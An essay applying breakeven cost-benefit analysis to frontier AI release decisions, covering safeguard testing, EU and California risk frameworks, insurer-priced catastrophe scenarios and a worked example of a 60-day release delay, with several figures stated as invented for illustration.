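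A test that finds no way past a model's safeguards may prove little. Under the rule Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would succeed about 10,000 times. Failed attempts by testers who are more skilled than ordinary users are better evidence, though real attackers can learn from one another after the release. For similar reasons, OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

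OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The breakeven method can show when such caution is worth its cost. For example, extra safeguards might cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model is above the threshold. They are then worthwhile if the chance that it is above the threshold is more than 10 percent. If they would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, the chance only needs to be more than 0.1 percent.

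### What the law requires

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk that meets set criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company wrote for the code, and also the framework that California requires.

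OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in these three areas, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might no longer hold. Otherwise, it will not deploy the model without more safeguards. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory.

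That record resembles what Sunstein calls a conditional justification, and a breakeven probability would fit well in it. OpenAI could write, for example, that a release is worthwhile unless it adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack, and say what evidence would change its mind. But OpenAI gives no number for "acceptable" when it describes how it accepts risk, so a regulator can more easily check whether it followed its process than whether it reached the right answer.

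OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, among other things, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The two triggers are not equivalent, since 50 deaths come to $500 million at $10 million per statistical life. More importantly, the definition covers a very wide range of losses. An open release worth $100 million more than a restricted one breaks even at a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion incident, but at a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. A developer that set one acceptable probability for the whole category would be much too strict about the smallest incidents or much too lax about the largest.

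California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover internal use as well as releases. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A release worth $100 million would pay for a hundred maximum fines. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, since a commitment to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. Its main benefit is probably that outsiders can read the frameworks and notice when a company weakens them.

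### Writing the catastrophe before pricing it

All of these policies lack an estimate of harm. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied also scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has proposed a way to work on both problems.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing frontier AI with medicine. A regulator considering a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want to know. They also tend to assume that nothing worse could happen than what already has.

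The proposed process has three steps:

1. A team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, give each story a probability and a loss.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures that inform their judgment.

The teams then repeat the process, each learning from the other's work. In the proposal's model, every possible catastrophe is unimagined, imagined but not yet observed, or already observed. Each round moves some catastrophes out of the unimagined category, where nobody can estimate their harm.

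In the simplest model, borrowed from insurance, catastrophes happen at random and their losses vary, so the expected loss is again *fL* a year. An analyst who looks only at history would set *f* to zero for any kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. The prices below are invented to show how the process would account for such catastrophes.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss per year |
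|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers shut down a software supplier used by hospitals | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| A cyberattack stops a country's payment system for a week | 1 in 200 | $40 billion | $200 million |
| An engineered virus causes a pandemic | 1 in 50,000 | $10 trillion | $200 million |
| Total | | | $500 million |

For a release decision, the underwriters would have to price each scenario twice, once with the release and once without. If the release raised the total from $500 million to $560 million a year, its benefits would have to be worth at least $60 million a year to break even.

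Repeating the process could also give a rough idea of how much is still missing. If analysts found $500 million in expected losses in the first round, another $200 million in the second and $80 million in the third, each new round would be adding 40 percent as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, all later rounds together would add only about $53 million. It might not continue, because the hardest catastrophe to imagine could also be the worst. Still, an analyst who saw the additions growing from round to round would know that the current total was far too low, which breakeven analysis alone would not show.

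### Why the writers should not set the price

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should stay independent, and that analysts should study several kinds of risk in parallel. They also recommend stories that describe in detail the causes and what could limit the damage.

The reasons independence would help are clear even without the model. People who have spent weeks on a story are likely to find it convincing. Vivid details can also make a story seem more probable, although each added detail makes it less so. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six is 1 in 64. An underwriter can go through the steps one at a time and ask what would prevent each. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. The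 separation also protects the writers, because underwriters who chose the scenarios might leave out the ones they did not know how to price.

The underwriters' probabilities are the weak point, because underwriters are good at pricing events that resemble past claims, and most of these events would not. Their numbers would be expert judgments, like those in the insurance model that LaTourrette and Willis used for terrorism. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so a company with $50 billion in capital has little commercial reason to distinguish a $50 billion loss from a $50 trillion one. That matters less here than in an insurance market, because the exercise is meant to inform decisions and nobody has to sell a policy at the estimated price, though this also means underwriters lose nothing if their estimates are wrong.

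Experiments can help estimate some of the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the model to cause mass harm. The models RAND tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026. No experiment can be run for the largest risks, and people who needed a probability have often assumed one. Jones assumed 1 percent for extinction, and Gan assumed 75 percent for losing control. These are different events, and neither figure came from data that could persuade someone who started with a very different estimate.

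### Asking insurers for the loss alone

The US government already requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it require the same for the most severe AI risks.

The existing exercise gives insurers a specific scenario. For its 2024 request, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. It gave the wind speed and direction and named the neighbourhoods at the edge of the contaminated area. Insurers had to estimate the damage to the property they cover there, the cost of interrupted business, and claims for injured workers. They could do this even though no such attack had happened, because they knew which buildings and employers they insured.

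The request does not cover how likely the attack is. An ordinary risk estimate would need that probability, but breakeven analysis needs only the loss, so people can calculate the breakeven point without agreeing on a probability. Suppose insurers reported that a specified cyberattack would cost them $40 billion, and an open release of a model was worth $2 billion more than a restricted one. The open release would break even if it added 5 percentage points to the chance of that attack.

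However, insurers would report only their own losses. In the Atlanta scenario, they could assume that workers' claims covered only medical expenses, and many people and businesses have no insurance against such events. The true loss would therefore be larger than $40 billion, and the breakeven probability lower than 5 percent. If the full loss were $200 billion, the breakeven probability would be 1 percent. A developer that expected an open release to raise the probability of the event by more than 5 percentage points would know that the release was a mistake. One that expected an increase of 2 or 3 points could not conclude that the release was justified without an upper bound on the loss, which the insurers' figures cannot provide.

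## A breakeven calculation for delaying a release

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could offer it to the public today as an online service. Its safety staff want another 60 days to improve the safeguards. They fear that somebody will use the model to cause a catastrophe, but they can't say how likely that is.

If the public loses $100 million of value for each day without the model, a 60-day delay costs $6 billion. At $13 million per death, the delay breaks even when it prevents about 460 deaths on average. To turn that number into a probability, the developer has to choose a specific catastrophe.

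| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss | Breakeven reduction in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 4.6 percentage points |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 1 in 2,200 |
| 8 billion | $104 quadrillion | 1 in 17 million |

The assumed size of the harm determines whether the delay seems worthwhile. Few people would expect two months of work to lower the chance of harm by 4.6 percentage points, but hardly anyone could rule out a reduction of 1 in 17 million. An opponent of the delay can cite the top row and a supporter the bottom row while agreeing on the facts. The bottom row applies the value of a statistical life far beyond the small risks it was meant for. But even if the loss were a hundred times smaller, the breakeven reduction would be about 1 in 170,000, which is still too small to rule out.

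Testing one catastrophe at a time is part of the trouble. Suppose the extra work would lower the chance of the smallest catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the middle one by 1 in 5,000 and the largest by 1 in 50 million. These reductions would be worth $1.3 billion, $2.6 billion and $2.1 billion. None would justify the delay alone, but together they would just about cover its cost. Ziosi and colleagues found that under their safety frameworks, developers tend to accept or reject each risk separately, often with no guidance on how to add the risks up. A developer using this approach could reject a delay that is worth its cost.

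### What a day of access is worth

The best evidence on the value of AI to the public comes from surveys. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for a hypothetical payment chosen at random between $1 and $500. They estimated from 1,908 answers in March 2026 that the average user would need $124.50. For 115 million adult users, this comes to $172 billion a year, or about $470 million a day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the total to $183 billion a year for July 2026, or about $500 million a day.

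These averages depend heavily on a minority of users. Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11.50, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be only $43 million a day. But 12 percent refused even $500, and the estimate caps each user's value at that amount. Benefits, like harms, can have fat tails. On the curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted to the answers, raising the cap to $1,000 would increase the average by roughly 60 percent, and removing it would make the average infinite.

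More importantly, the survey asked about losing every AI tool, whereas a delay deprives people only of the new model's improvement over the ones they already have. The average value per user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. Across 115 million users, that is about $100 million a day, so the figure in the example equals what US users gained from eight months of improvements by every developer, including whatever people learned about using the tools. A single model would normally add less. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card payments that consumers increasingly treat AI services as substitutes. Between 20 and 45 percent of subscribers stay with a provider for a year, and switching rises around major releases.

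The survey also leaves out a lot, including the profits of businesses that use AI, users in other countries and faster scientific discovery. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity appeared small so far. But $100 million a day is about 0.1 percent of US output and would be hard to notice in the statistics, so the finding is mainly evidence against much higher estimates. A benefit of $100 million a day seems possible but generous for one new model.

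A developer has a figure for its own lost revenue, but that figure can understate or overstate the public's loss from a delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025, less than a tenth of the value they found for US users alone. Lost revenue overstates the public's loss when customers buy a similar service from a rival, because the public then loses almost nothing from the developer's lost sales.

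The breakeven point is 200 deaths if the true value is $43 million a day and 2,300 deaths if it is $500 million. These breakeven points differ by a factor of 12, while the catastrophes in the table differ in size by a factor of 800,000.

### How much risk the delay removes

Suppose the model, with its present safeguards, is equally likely to lead to the catastrophe that kills a million people on each day that the public can use it, until better models replace it 360 days from now. The improved safeguards would stop 80 percent of the harm. The 60-day delay removes all of the risk while it lasts and 80 percent of the risk for the other 300 days, or 83 percent of the total. The delay breaks even if the total risk of releasing now is about 1 in 1,800.

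The table complicates this. Each of the first five rows keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the last row replaces the careless rival with a careful one.

| Assumption added | Cost of the delay | Share of the risk removed | Breakeven risk of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | 83% | 1 in 1,800 |
| People recover a third of the lost value later | $4 billion | 83% | 1 in 2,700 |
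| The new safeguards have an even chance of failing | $4 billion | 50% | 1 in 1,600 |
| The delay itself costs 100 lives | $5.3 billion | 50% | 1 in 1,200 |
| A careless rival releases an equivalent model on day 30 | $2.65 billion | 8% | 1 in 410 |
| The rival is careful instead | $2.65 billion | 48% | 1 in 2,400 |

People recover some of the lost value because they can do some tasks later. A museum that wants to translate its archive can start in March instead of January and lose very little, but someone who needed help with a form due in January recovers none of it.

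Extra time also doesn't guarantee better safeguards. After developers slowed some of their work in 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing." If the new safeguards fail completely, the delay removes only the risk of the 60 days themselves. Even that reduction depends on the danger building up with time in use. Gan distinguishes this kind of risk from risk that comes with each gain in capability, however slowly developers make it. If the danger came with the release itself, waiting alone would only postpone it, and the delay would remove 40 percent of the risk instead of 50.

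The 100 lives represent deaths that occur because doctors find treatments later and defenders fail to stop some attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains that he expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. There is no good estimate of how many deaths a two-month delay would cause, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* offers one approach. It argues that regulation kills people by making them poorer and so less able to protect themselves, and suggests about one death for every $75 million of cost. At that rate, a $6 billion delay would cause 80 deaths. That is probably too high, because much of the $6 billion is the value of convenience that people get cheaply or for free, and losing it doesn't leave them with less money for a doctor.

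The rival has the largest effect on the calculation. If an equivalent model appears on day 30, customers can switch to it, which halves the cost of the delay. But attackers can switch too. Assuming they need only one poorly protected model, 330 of the 360 days of danger will happen whatever the developer does, and releasing now adds only the other 30. The delay is therefore one sixth as useful as it would be without the rival.

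A careful rival has the opposite effect. It serves customers but gives attackers little help, so the delay removes almost as much risk as it would without a rival. A developer that says "someone else will release it anyway" therefore needs to show that the other company's safeguards are weak. The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for accidents. Each additional model adds its own risk of escaping its owner's control, so a rival's release doesn't cancel the benefit of holding back.

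The delay should also beat the developer's best alternative, which is to give vetted customers, such as hospitals and security teams, access at once and make everyone else wait 60 days. Suppose this halves the cost of waiting, including the lives lost, and leaves a tenth of the usual daily risk during those 60 days. Without a rival, this option costs $2.65 billion and removes 48 percent of the risk, while keeping everyone out costs $5.3 billion and removes 50 percent. Keeping the vetted customers out as well is worthwhile only if the risk of releasing now is above about 1 in 80.

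### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently delayed a model at an earlier stage, pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

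The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much this would slow dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, and Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The company continues its research while the training run waits, so it recovers most of the lost time.

The same forecasters expect a larger delay from a rule that makes a developer wait before using each new model for its own research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if it continued, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and systems that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes as law, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI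 by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These waits restrict a developer's own research use rather than public release, but they show that the length of a pause can be a very poor measure of its effect.

The forecast of 2 to 3 days also doesn't show whether Anthropic's delay was worthwhile, because slowing capabilities was not its main purpose. If the public gets the next model six weeks late, at $100 million a day, the delay costs $4.2 billion and breaks even if it prevents about 320 deaths on average. If progress catches up quickly enough that the public loses only two and a half days, the delay costs $250 million and breaks even at 19 deaths prevented. Either way, most of the benefit has to come from better security and alignment, which the forecast does not measure.

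The baseline is uncertain as well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have had little effect, good or bad. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the company's original schedule.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety work can reduce the risks of AI. Amodei thinks the right choices can make them very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. Even if Lifland is right, a 60-day delay could be worthwhile, though it would leave nearly all of the risk in place. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and ten years of steady work would eliminate it. Sixty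 days of that work would lower the risk by about 0.16 percentage points, or 1 in 600, which is more than three times the reduction needed to break even on a catastrophe that kills a million people.

### What carries over from the earlier cases

Because food poisoning is common, the FDA could compare its breakeven point, 157,000 illnesses prevented a year, with a long record of cases. An AI developer has no such record of catastrophes, so it can check only part of its estimate. Tests of the old and new safeguards can measure something like the 80 percent in the example, which is *r* in the notation of the security rules. They can't measure *f*, how often a capable person will seriously try to cause a catastrophe, so that remains a judgment.

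The correction for attackers who change targets still applies, with a careless rival's model as the other target. The assumption that *r* stays the same is weaker, because one person who finds a way past a model's filters can post it online for everyone, whereas every hijacker has to get through the cockpit door. A test on the day of release would not detect methods found later. If attackers learned to defeat the new safeguards 100 days after the release, the delay in the simplest case would remove 39 percent of the risk instead of 83 percent.

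Whether the developer can undo the release matters even more. Ziosi and colleagues describe guidance under which developers reassess the risk after adding safeguards, and halt or recall a model if the risk is still unacceptable. With an online service, the developer can do this and recalculate the breakeven point every month. With downloadable weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Sixty days spent improving those safeguards might then avoid only the risk of the 60 days, which raises the breakeven risk in the simplest case from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 360. A delay before publishing weights is valuable mainly if the developer might learn something that makes it decide not to publish them. The arithmetic is still correct, but it doesn't include that possibility.

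An AI model's release benefits its users, but a catastrophe could kill people anywhere, including people who have never used it. Airport scanners are different because the passengers who pay for them also benefit from them. Adding up everyone's gains and losses still makes sense for an AI model, provided the analyst counts the same people on both sides. Suppose the $100 million daily cost of delay covers only Americans. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 41,000 would be American, and counting only those would raise the breakeven reduction from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 90. It is better to count everyone when a danger crosses borders, but then the cost of delay should include the benefits that foreign users lose.

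The developer's own profit and loss cannot stand in for this sum. If its owners could lose at most $1 trillion, a catastrophe that kills a million people would cost them no more than one that kills 77,000, so they would accept 13 times as much risk of the larger catastrophe as they should. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up."

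Competition was hardly an issue for the scanners because TSA could impose them at airports across the country, whereas a single AI developer cannot impose a delay on its competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. A report summarised by Fudan University concluded that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause in several countries.

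The breakeven method can roughly estimate how much coordination helps. In the example with the careless rival, delaying alone costs $2.65 billion and removes 8 percent of the risk. If both companies wait 60 days and share their improved safeguards, the cost doubles to $5.3 billion because the public has no substitute, but the delay removes 50 percent of the risk, about six times as much. The method therefore works best for a government or a group of companies that can bind everyone. A company acting alone can use it only after predicting what its rivals will do.

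The last difference is how fast people learn. Officials could see within a year whether children ate healthier school lunches. A developer can learn even faster about simple misuse, because automated testers can try a new filter thousands of times a day. But annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models start to show problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those involving swarms of models, long tasks or memory. If a trial of such a system takes a month, a 60-day delay leaves time for only two rounds. Masur and Posner's advice to publish a guess and then test it still holds, but the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

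### A form for a release analysis

A developer could fit the whole analysis on one page. The version below is for the 60-day example with no rival expected, and it supposes that an outside panel has put the risk of releasing now at 1 in 1,000. The panel, the other judges and most of the values are invented.

| Option | Cost compared with releasing now | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk of releasing now is above |
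|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | None | None | |
| Vetted customers now, everyone else after 60 days | $2.65 billion | 48% | 1 in 2,400 |
| Nobody for 60 days | $5.3 billion | 50% | 1 in 1,200, or 1 in 80 to beat vetted access |

At 1 in 1,000, vetted access is the best of the three. The rest of the form lists the assumptions behind that choice. The last column gives the value at which an immediate release would become better than vetted access if nothing else changed.

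| Assumption | Value used | Evidence | Who judged it | Release now if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of releasing now, over 360 days | 1 in 1,000 | Tests of how much the model helps attackers, and expert judgment | Outside panel | Below 1 in 2,400 |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | Past pandemics | Epidemiologists | Below 420,000 |
| Value of access per day | $100 million | Surveys of users | Economists | Above $280 million |
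| Chance that the new safeguards work | 50% | Record of earlier safeguards | Outside testers | Below 8% |
| Lives lost if nobody has access for 60 days | 100 | Planned medical and defensive uses | Doctors and security experts | Above 660 |
| Arrival of a careless rival's equivalent model | Not within 360 days | Rivals' past releases and published safeguards | Government evaluators | Within about 110 days |

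The last column helps show which disagreements matter. The economists could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the decision, and the new safeguards need only a small chance of working. The entry about rivals is much less secure. If leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a rival is quite likely to have an equivalent model within 110 days, and the decision then depends on how well that rival protects it. The developer should investigate that before paying for another survey of users.

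The column for judges is there because a developer loses sales if the answer is to wait, and so has an interest in the answer. Outside judges can be wrong too, but they don't have that interest. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block releases, even though he expects contested judgments, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

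The form also needs a date and conditions for reopening it. In this example, the developer would fill it in again when the new safeguards are ready, when a rival announces an equivalent model, or if vetted customers misuse the model more than expected. The form should also cover emergencies. annawang suggests letting an auditor approve early use of one named version of a model to respond to a specific incident, for example when a harmful model is already causing damage and a new version could counter it. Delaying that one use could cost far more than $100 million a day.
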